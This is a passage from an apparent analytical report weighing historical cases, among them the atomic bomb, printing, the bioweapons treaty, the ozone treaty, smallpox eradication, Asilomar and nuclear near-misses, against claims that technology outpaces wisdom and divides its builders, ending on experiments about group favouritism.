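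Better information would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Franck and colleagues were too hopeful, at least about Stalin, when they wrote that every country wanted an agreement and that only a lack of trust stood in the way.

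The search for domestic rules divided the builders in other ways. In October 1945 Congress considered a bill that gave the army a large role in atomic energy. Oppenheimer and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant supported it, while most of the younger scientists fought it. The opponents won a law with more civilian control, but the campaign took energy they might have put into the international plans. That law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, was passed within a year of Hiroshima. It was itself a rule that separated the builders, because it barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, its partner in the wartime project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep cooperating, but most officials knew nothing of their agreement. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

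### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Franck and colleagues had expected an atomic bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to destroy about three square miles of a city. The commissioners described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, and wrote that they could not settle the question among themselves, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

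They asked their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, though for different reasons; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Oppenheimer and five others believed that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", and wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally (Oppenheimer, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, 1949). Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and described the bomb's practical effect as "almost one of genocide" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014).

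The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, as did Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported it. Their chairman by then was Bradley, whose remark about ethical infants the essayists often quote. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950.

By 1949, several scientists had changed sides since 1945. Oppenheimer and Fermi had accepted the use of the atomic bomb but now opposed building the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence, who may have wanted a demonstration in 1945, was now among the hydrogen bomb's most active supporters. Seaborg had signed the Franck Report, but before the 1949 meeting he wrote that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back. The scientists did not divide by language either. Szilard and Teller had both grown up in Budapest speaking Hungarian, yet Teller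 declined to sign Szilard's petition. All this counts against the group claim, since we would not expect people who cooperate mainly within fixed groups to switch so freely.

By 1954 the Commission had suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board heard the case against him that spring. Most of the charges concerned his left-wing friends and associations, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In the exchanges printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, got him to concede that in 1949 he had opposed the whole hydrogen bomb programme, not just a rushed version of it. Robb also pressed him on whether the advisers had been unanimous, given Seaborg's letter.

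Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Commission upheld the decision four to one. When Teller visited Los Alamos that summer, an old colleague refused to shake his hand. In 1945 the scientists had argued over a shared problem, but nine years later some of them could no longer work together, and Teller said he distrusted Oppenheimer because he did not understand him well enough.

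### The bomb or the Cold War

The physicist York describes the intervening events in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. In 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of Berlin. In 1949 Communists won the civil war in China. Perhaps these events, rather than any lack of rules for the bomb, turned the scientists against one another.

The timing gives some support to each explanation. Franck and the panel disagreed in June 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies, so the Cold War cannot explain how the argument began. But nobody lost a career over it that summer. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition, did find official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and he suspects that someone used them for retaliation. The serious penalties came later, after the discovery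 of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a congressional committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon in 1948 as a weak link in atomic security.

People who had never worked on a weapon suffered in the same way. Hollywood studios began blacklisting writers in 1947, and the State Department dismissed diplomats whom politicians blamed for the Communist victory in China. Friends testified against friends in these cases too. That screenwriters suffered as well suggests the bomb was not the main cause of the bitterness.

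The bomb may have helped to cause the Cold War, and so indirectly the split. The United States hid the project from its Soviet ally, and the Soviet Union spied on it, so each side learned that the other had deceived it. But the two governments also quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and would have done so without the bomb. Most likely, the bomb gave the scientists something serious to disagree about, while the Cold War made disagreement look like disloyalty. The case of the atomic scientists therefore supports the gap claim fairly well, but the division claim only in part. It gives more support to Ogburn and Tegmark's reverse effect, since rivalry between states did much to prevent effective rules.

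### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by about 1455. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, which the Church offered as relief from punishment for sin, and within a few decades Western Christianity had split into hostile churches. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that this split could not have happened without the press. The authorities could usually contain earlier critics of the papacy because those critics depended on scribes. Printers could produce thousands of copies of Luther's pamphlets before anyone could answer them. Eisenstein also thought that print made the quarrel harder to end, because a position printed in thousands of identical copies was difficult to withdraw.

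The historian Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were full of errors and pirated text, and that readers came to trust them only after generations of work by printers and booksellers. His objection weakens Eisenstein's argument about permanence more than her argument about speed. Bohemia is a harder case for her because a lasting religious split took place there without a press. The followers of Jan Hus broke with Rome after the Church burned him in 1415, defeated several crusades and kept their own form of worship, all before Gutenberg.

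The economist Jared Rubin tested the connection in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) by comparing whether European cities with and without a press by 1500 later became Protestant. A rich town with many readers might attract a printer and also be more open to Luther, so a simple comparison could mislead. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had an early press. The first printers learned the craft from Gutenberg or his associates and spread outwards, so nearby towns were more likely to get a press early, whatever their people thought about religion. Using only the differences in printing that distance predicts, and allowing for features such as a city's size and its distance from Luther's Wittenberg, he estimated that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points.

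That is a large effect, and the method is much better than pointing to the dates. But it assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Cities near Mainz also shared a language and an emperor with Luther's first followers, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Venice had more presses than almost any other city and stayed Catholic. So printing probably made the Reformation more likely to succeed in a given place, but local rulers could still stop it.

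The Church had rules for the press before Luther. The archbishop of Mainz began censoring translations in 1485, and Pope Leo X required approval for every new book in 1515. The rules failed because the people who had to enforce them disagreed. Luther's own prince, the Elector of Saxony, protected him, while the duke who ruled neighbouring Leipzig banned his books. By 1524 Leipzig's printers were complaining that they could not even give the Catholic pamphlets away. The printers cared more about staying in business than about any religious differences among themselves, so the division was among readers and rulers more than among printers. It is also doubtful that stricter censorship would have been wise. A writer who counts this case as a gap between wisdom and technology has to say what a wise rule would have been. The best candidate is religious toleration, which would have permitted the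 split and prevented the wars.

The account of printing in Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983) is closer to the Babel story, because it describes a shift from one shared language to many. Latin had linked educated people across Europe, and at first printers sold mainly to them. In 1501 Parisian printers produced 88 editions, all but eight in Latin. Once that market was full, printers turned to the far larger number who could read only their own language, and from 1575 most Paris editions were in French. Luther's works made up about a third of all German-language books sold between 1518 and 1525.

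No printer could afford to publish in every dialect, so each chose a form that people over a wide area could read. Speakers of different kinds of French or English who could barely understand one another in conversation could now read the same page. Anderson thought that such readers gradually came to see themselves as a nation. Printing therefore replaced Latin with several national languages and, on paper at least, hundreds of local dialects with a few standard languages. Whether it divided Europeans depends on which Europeans one considers. A scholar in Kraków who wrote to colleagues in Paris eventually lost the language they had in common, but a farmer's daughter in Saxony who learned to read had never shared it. The new groups were larger than the old ones and better able to fight one another, as in Russell's account of the telegraph and cheap newspapers.

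### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and the ban covered germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". That wording was far-sighted. Biologists were only just learning to move genes from one organism to another, so the ban was in place before anyone could use the technique to make a weapon.

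The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry and used genetic engineering to look for deadlier strains. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed bad meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues were able to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. They showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

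Governments had foreseen the danger and agreed on a limit, but they could not find out who was breaking it because the convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove for atomic weapons. President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme only in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

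Ken Alibek, the former second in command at Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He stopped believing it when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. Distrust between states came first here, and the rule failed partly because of it. The scientists mostly kept working. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989, but one defector after fifteen years does not amount to a divided profession. The case supports the gap claim, provided that "wisdom" includes keeping a promise as well as making one, but it does not support the division claim.

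### How much a chosen case can prove

History News Network's five examples are all technologies that, in the essayist's view, people have failed to control. Someone who picks cases this way will always find a gap between wisdom and technology. Suppose there have been a hundred dangerous technologies, rules came late for fifty and in time for the other fifty, and the users split in ten cases from each group. Late rules would then have made no difference to whether users split, yet a writer could still fill a book with the ten cases where rules came late and users split. To test the division claim, an investigator would have to choose the technologies before looking at what happened, and include ones that have attracted little attention.

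A single case is better at showing the order of events. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early history of the bomb is only one observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise studying the many decisions within it instead of treating the outcome as the evidence. They also admit that historians know much more about what happened in Washington than in Moscow.

A case followed in this way can refute a general claim. The British-American split shows that a rule made quickly can divide partners, and the Hussites show that a church can break apart without a printing press. Drawing a positive lesson for another technology is much harder. Signore Galilei concludes from the Baruch Plan that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly, but is "not entirely sure" which of the plan's lessons matter most for AI. Even that conclusion is uncertain,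 because the convention was a limited measure and the Soviet Union, its largest member, ignored it.

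## Historical cases offered against the thesis

People who think humanity handles dangerous technology well can also cite many examples, usually the ozone layer, smallpox, genetic engineering and the absence so far of nuclear war. The three questions asked about the atomic bomb apply here too: whether the technology got ahead of the rules, whether the people who built or used it became divided, and whether the first caused the second.

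### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal industrial chemicals. They don't burn or poison anyone, and from the 1930s manufacturers put them into refrigerators and later into spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that their stability made them dangerous. CFCs last for decades, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

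The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. A few other countries did the same, but industry kept finding new uses for the chemicals. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

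Winn's *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (2026) presents the treaty as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole and its cause. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists still disagreed about its cause. The flights that firmly linked it to chlorine took place in the same weeks as the signing. The hole must have frightened some voters and ministers, but by Benedick's account governments agreed to limits mainly because of a theory about future harm. If the gap claim is right, we would expect governments to do this rarely.

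The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon replaced that target with a full phase-out, which rich countries had to complete by 1996. They could act quickly because the treaty lets a large majority of members tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratifying a new agreement, and because panels of scientists regularly advise them on whether to tighten those limits.

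Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and customers. India and China, which expected to build many refrigerators, held out for money. Poorer countries already had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay them for the extra cost of replacing CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

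Chemical companies had attacked Molina and Rowland's theory for years, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits. It could hope to sell the substitutes, and it did not want rules that bound American firms alone. One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, does not deplete the ozone layer but traps heat, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

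WMO reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The size of the hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air there cold. NOAA (2026) ranked that year's hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. A scientist quoted there estimated that it would have been roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Either year alone could mislead, which is a reason to rely on the chemical trend instead.

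The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, compared with the half-century delay that Ogburn found for accident laws. The ozone layer is taking much longer to recover. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, but not until about 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the first warning.

The rules also exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators believed that only 0.5 per cent leaked out. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption against measurements of the air in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Researchers now put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent, Winn explains, which would delay the ozone layer's recovery from 2066 to 2073. The treaty's members have already set up a working group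 on the problem. In 2018 the same kind of monitoring revealed that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions dropped within about two years.

All this is good evidence that institutions can learn, but the conditions were unusually favorable. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate from the 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have come to about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. In the calculation with twenty equal countries, each country spent too little on safety because most of the benefit went to the others, whereas a large country's own share of the benefit from cutting CFCs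 was enough to justify the expense.

Few companies made CFCs, no army depended on them, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating from abroad. The atomic bomb in 1946 had only the first of these advantages, a small number of producers. Governments quarreled over CFCs, with the Americans and the European Community on opposite sides for much of the negotiation, but the lack of rules led them to agree instead of dividing them. The case therefore counts against the division claim and against any version of the gap claim that has no exceptions. It is weaker evidence about whether people will accept a limit that requires a large sacrifice.

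### Smallpox

At the World Health Organization's annual assembly in Minneapolis in 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that its members wipe out smallpox. He quoted a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, the inventor of the vaccine, predicting that future nations would know the disease only from history. The assembly agreed the following year but gave the work little money. In 1966 it approved a more serious programme by two votes.

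An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives tropical heat, and an American company waived its royalties on a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. Teams learned to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each patient instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. Smallpox was killing perhaps two million people a year when the programme began in earnest in 1967. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977.

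Historians have often left the smallpox eradication programme out of their accounts of the Cold War, as Erez Manela complained in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). The programme poses a problem for the group claim, because officials from hostile blocs who spoke different languages worked together for more than a decade. It helped that neither side lost anything by the other's success. Smallpox was also well suited to eradication, because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected people for years.

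The smallpox vaccine was a technology for saving lives, so its use against the disease tests whether people can cooperate, not whether they can restrain themselves. The record on restraint is much worse. Ken Alibek wrote that the Soviet military was growing smallpox virus as a weapon while Soviet factories were supplying vaccine to the world, and that it aimed to keep a stockpile of many tonnes after the disease had gone. If he is right, the same government was cooperating sincerely on one use of virology and cheating on another.

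### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment until they knew more about the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

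About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused research. They argued hard. James Watson had signed the letter but now thought the pause should simply end. Several participants later recalled that an evening session on legal liability focused the group's attention. On the last morning nearly everyone accepted a scheme that required more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments and ruled out some experiments for the time being. They also favoured using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into binding rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

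Here the builders of a technology saw a possible danger, stopped, and stayed together while they worked out rules. Few cases fit the gap claim or the division claim worse. No one can know how much harm the rules prevented, since the experiments may have been safe all along, but the people who had to decide in 1975 did not know whether they were safe.

Critics have mostly complained about what the meeting left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda to reach agreement on laboratory safety in three and a half days. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up laboratories to apply the new methods to weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, shared his objection and in 1976 imposed its own moratorium on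 the riskier work at Harvard and MIT.

This criticism is fair, though what it objects to partly explains the success. The members of a small profession, who knew one another and mostly got their grants from a few public agencies, could agree on a narrow question about bacteria. In a 2008 retrospective in *Nature*, Berg himself doubted that the approach would work for disputes in which companies had money at stake and people held strong opposing values.

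### Nuclear weapons since 1945

At a press conference in March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil.

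Kennedy qualified his warning with the words "unless we are successful", so the fact that nine countries have nuclear weapons does not prove him wrong. Governments did what he wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged most countries to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspectors, in return for help with nuclear power and a vague promise that the countries that already had the weapons would disarm. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany, and threatened to abandon South Korea and Taiwan if they built bombs. Anyone who calls this wisdom has to count a good deal of bullying as part of it. But the result was still a rule that slowed the spread of a technology that dozens of countries could have copied.

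No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see using one as shameful, and that this restrained them even when the enemy could not retaliate. Ordinary people may feel the taboo less. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran, and around half preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

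Others put the record down to luck, and point to incidents such as these:

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | A bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps | A single low-voltage switch stayed in the safe position |
| October 1962 | American ships harried a Soviet submarine near Cuba, and its captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo | Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him |
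| November 1979 | A training program put a huge Soviet attack on American warning screens | Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm |
| January 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | Operators saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia |

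Not all of these incidents came equally close to nuclear war. The submarine story rests largely on one crew member's memory, and others who served in the flotilla have questioned it. Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known episodes in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) and concluded that prudent people and working safeguards explain the outcome better than luck does. His case is strong for 1979 and 1995, when staff showed institutional wisdom by using the independent checks built into the system. The 1983 incident is more worrying. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, but he later admitted that he had not been certain, and a more obedient officer might have been on duty.

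The length of the peace is only limited evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. More than one country has had the bomb for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be about 2 per cent, so the average risk has probably been below 5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 46 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 per cent a year, though it does not show that the risk was that high. If the risk were 1 per cent a year from now on, a nuclear war in the next 70 years would be slightly more likely than not.

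Arms control has weakened. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, a fall that owes much to treaties and the end of the Cold War. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that about 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. China has never accepted a numerical limit.

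The nuclear record moderately supports the gap claim. People have learned to handle these weapons better than Kennedy feared, but some of the rules have lapsed while the weapons remain. The record counts against a strong version of the harm claim, because states that deeply distrusted each other have so far avoided nuclear war.

### Whether division helped Europe

Some historians argue that political division has benefited people. The Roman Empire at its height ruled perhaps four in five Europeans, and no later state came close. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the empire made modern growth possible. Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunited most of their region, whereas European rulers had to compete with their neighbours for money, skill and trade, and had to bargain with merchants and parliaments to get them.

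Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) explains how Europe's political division helped science, since a ruler or church could silence a thinker only within its own territory. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo and forbade the printing of his works, a publisher in Leiden brought out his most important book on physics in 1638. Descartes did much of his work in the Dutch Republic, and Pierre Bayle went there to escape persecution in France.

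The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, except that here the action is beneficial. Suppose a good idea looks odd, so that any one ruler has only a 20 per cent chance of supporting it. That is its chance under a single emperor, but if ten rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is about 89 per cent. Division raises the chance that somebody will act on a harmful idea, such as a plague, as well as on a useful one, such as a telescope.

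Mokyr adds the condition that Europe's scholars belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a network of people who wrote to one another across borders, read the same books and judged each other's work by shared standards. Without it, a thinker in a small state would have had a small audience, and an inventor in Prague would have learned nothing from one in London. Europe lacked joint political action, but its scholars kept their mutual understanding and much of their trust. In this report's terms, Europe was only partly fragmented, and Mokyr attributes its success to the combination of political division and a shared scholarly community.

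There are several objections. Competition between states meant war, and the Thirty Years' War killed a large part of the population of the German lands. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), argues that constant fighting made Europeans good at gunpowder weapons, which they then used to conquer other peoples. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), thinks that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because of accessible coal and land in the Americas. India was also politically divided for long periods and had no industrial revolution, while China under the Song dynasty was united over most of its core territory and extremely inventive. Scheidel and Mokyr know about these cases and have answers to them, but nobody can test how Europe would have developed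 under a single empire.

Even if they are right that division increased technological power, they have not shown that it made people better at using that power. The muskets that Hoffman describes came out of the same competition as the telescopes, so Europe's division may have both enriched the world and widened the gap between technology and wisdom.

### Beyond single cases

One way to address the problem of selective examples is to collect many cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large volumes that do this for chemicals, medicines and other hazards. Leaded petrol is a typical case. Experts warned about it at an American hearing in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available, but phase-outs began only in the 1970s. In Minamata, a Japanese town where a chemical factory discharged mercury into the bay, doctors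 identified the resulting disease in 1956, but the factory kept using the process responsible until 1968.

These delays fit the gap claim, but ignorance explains few of them. The European Environment Agency repeatedly found that there was enough evidence to act much earlier and that companies stalled. The American beryllium industry hired public relations firms to cast doubt on studies of lung disease among workers. Someone who knowingly profits from a hazard may lack moral wisdom, but the remedy is more like a better law than better understanding.

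The volumes cannot show how often rules come late, because of how the agency chose its cases. An editor, an editorial team and several groups of advisers picked the topics, looking mainly for what the agency calls "false negatives", warnings that nobody acted on. They then approached authors who had already studied each case extensively, often as participants. The first volume, of 2001, had 14 cases, and the list in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes "Halocarbons and the ozone 'hole'". Optimists treat the ozone case as their best success, but it also appears in this best-known catalogue of failures. The case supports both readings, because governments acted 13 years after the warning, which was sooner than they acted on lead but too late to prevent damage to the ozone layer.

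The agency did worry about this, and invited industry to send in examples of the opposite mistake, rules against a danger that turned out not to exist, but got none it could use. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists now had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was absent.

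Only four of the 88 cases passed. One was the American decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix and one died. The government set aside $135 million and 40 million people were vaccinated, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and the planting of extra maize in case a blight returned. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no government had acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks.

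Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their numbers don't fully support the claim that false alarms are rare. An opinion piece from Cambridge Network objects that their definition of a false alarm leaves out nearly everything and that the confidence level is a subjective judgment. The objection to the definition is the stronger one, because the count would rise from four to nearly twenty if half of the unsettled cases one day proved harmless and had led to regulation. The objection about subjectivity is weak, because Hansen and Tickner relied on international scientific reviews wherever they could find them.

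Four out of 88 is also only the share of complaints about over-regulation that held up, and most of those complaints came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. It doesn't measure how many warnings were false or how many regulations were unnecessary. Harm from too much regulation can also be harder to detect than harm from too little. Doctors could measure the lead that leaded petrol left in children's blood, but when an overcautious regulator keeps a useful drug off the market, there is no record of the patients it would have cured.

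Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, used a fairer method to compare how cautious the two sides were. Others had tried to answer this question with famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues gathered 403 existing lists of risks, merged the duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For each one, they scored which side had the stricter rules in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, and Europe became only modestly more cautious after about 1990. The most common pattern was no change. The famous disputes alone would have suggested a much clearer shift.

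The work took a team of researchers about two years. They acknowledge that their lists came mostly from English-language academic studies of what people worry about, so a technology that never worried anyone would not be on them.

A fair test of the gap and division claims would need to draw technologies at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a patent classification. Before looking at any outcomes, investigators would define the first credible warning, an effective limit and a split among the people who built or used the technology. Different people would judge the limits and the splits, so that knowing one could not bias the judgement of the other. A hundred technologies might be enough to detect a large effect. If 15 of 50 with late rules had split their users, against 5 of 50 with timely ones, chance alone would seldom produce the difference. Reliably distinguishing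 15 per cent from 10 per cent would require well over a thousand technologies. The sample would also have to include technologies that still have no effective limits, because dropping them would make institutions look faster than they are.

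## Experiments and long-run measures of cooperation

The group claim is easier to test in a laboratory than in an archive because psychologists can assign people to groups at random, which avoids bias in the choice of cases. The gap claim is harder to test in a laboratory, but decades of experiments and surveys offer some evidence on whether people have become less willing to cooperate.

### Groups made from almost nothing

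Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who had lost most of his family in the Holocaust, wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own side. He planned to start with groups so trivial that nobody would care about them, then add shared interests or old grievances until favouritism appeared.

In a 1971 experiment by Tajfel and three colleagues, schoolboys looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters told each boy privately which painter he had preferred, but they had assigned the boys to the two groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any money to himself.

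The boys favoured their own group at once, so Tajfel never got his neutral starting point. Some of the choices also tested whether they wanted more money for their group or a bigger lead over the other. On one list, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to an outsider, or move down the list towards 7 for the insider and 1 for the outsider. The boys leaned further towards the low end than a wish to enrich their own group could explain, giving up some of its money to keep it ahead.

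Psychologists still disagree about why people favour their own group. Tajfel thought that people draw part of their self-respect from their groups, however trivial the groups are. Others think that people expect favours from insiders and want to stay in good standing with them. Suppose a player knows that a partner is an insider, but the partner does not know that the player is one too. If self-respect is the motive, the player should favour the partner as usual, but if the second explanation is right, the favouritism should weaken because the player has less reason to expect a favour.

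Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu tested these ideas in 2014 by pooling 212 results from experiments on cooperation. To measure favouritism, they divided the average difference in how people treated insiders and outsiders by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual choices vary. The overall figure was 0.32, which psychologists call small to medium. If one choice about an insider and one about an outsider were picked at random, the insider would be treated better about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism.

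The figure was 0.19 when one player gave money to another, and 0.42 when the players' results depended on each other. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew that they shared a group. These results fit expected favours better than self-respect as an explanation, though the 0.19 suggests that membership alone has some effect. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments like Tajfel's since 1970 and found some of the strongest evidence for the effect of reminding people of social norms. If so, persuasion can produce some of this favouritism and presumably reduce it.

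### Compatriots and foreigners

Nationality is a less trivial way to group people than taste in painting. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) ran the same game with 18,411 people, chosen to match each country's population in age, sex and income. Each person made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. Each time, the player had ten units of money and could give any number of them to the partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. If both players gave everything, each would end with 20 units, but each player earned the most by keeping all ten.

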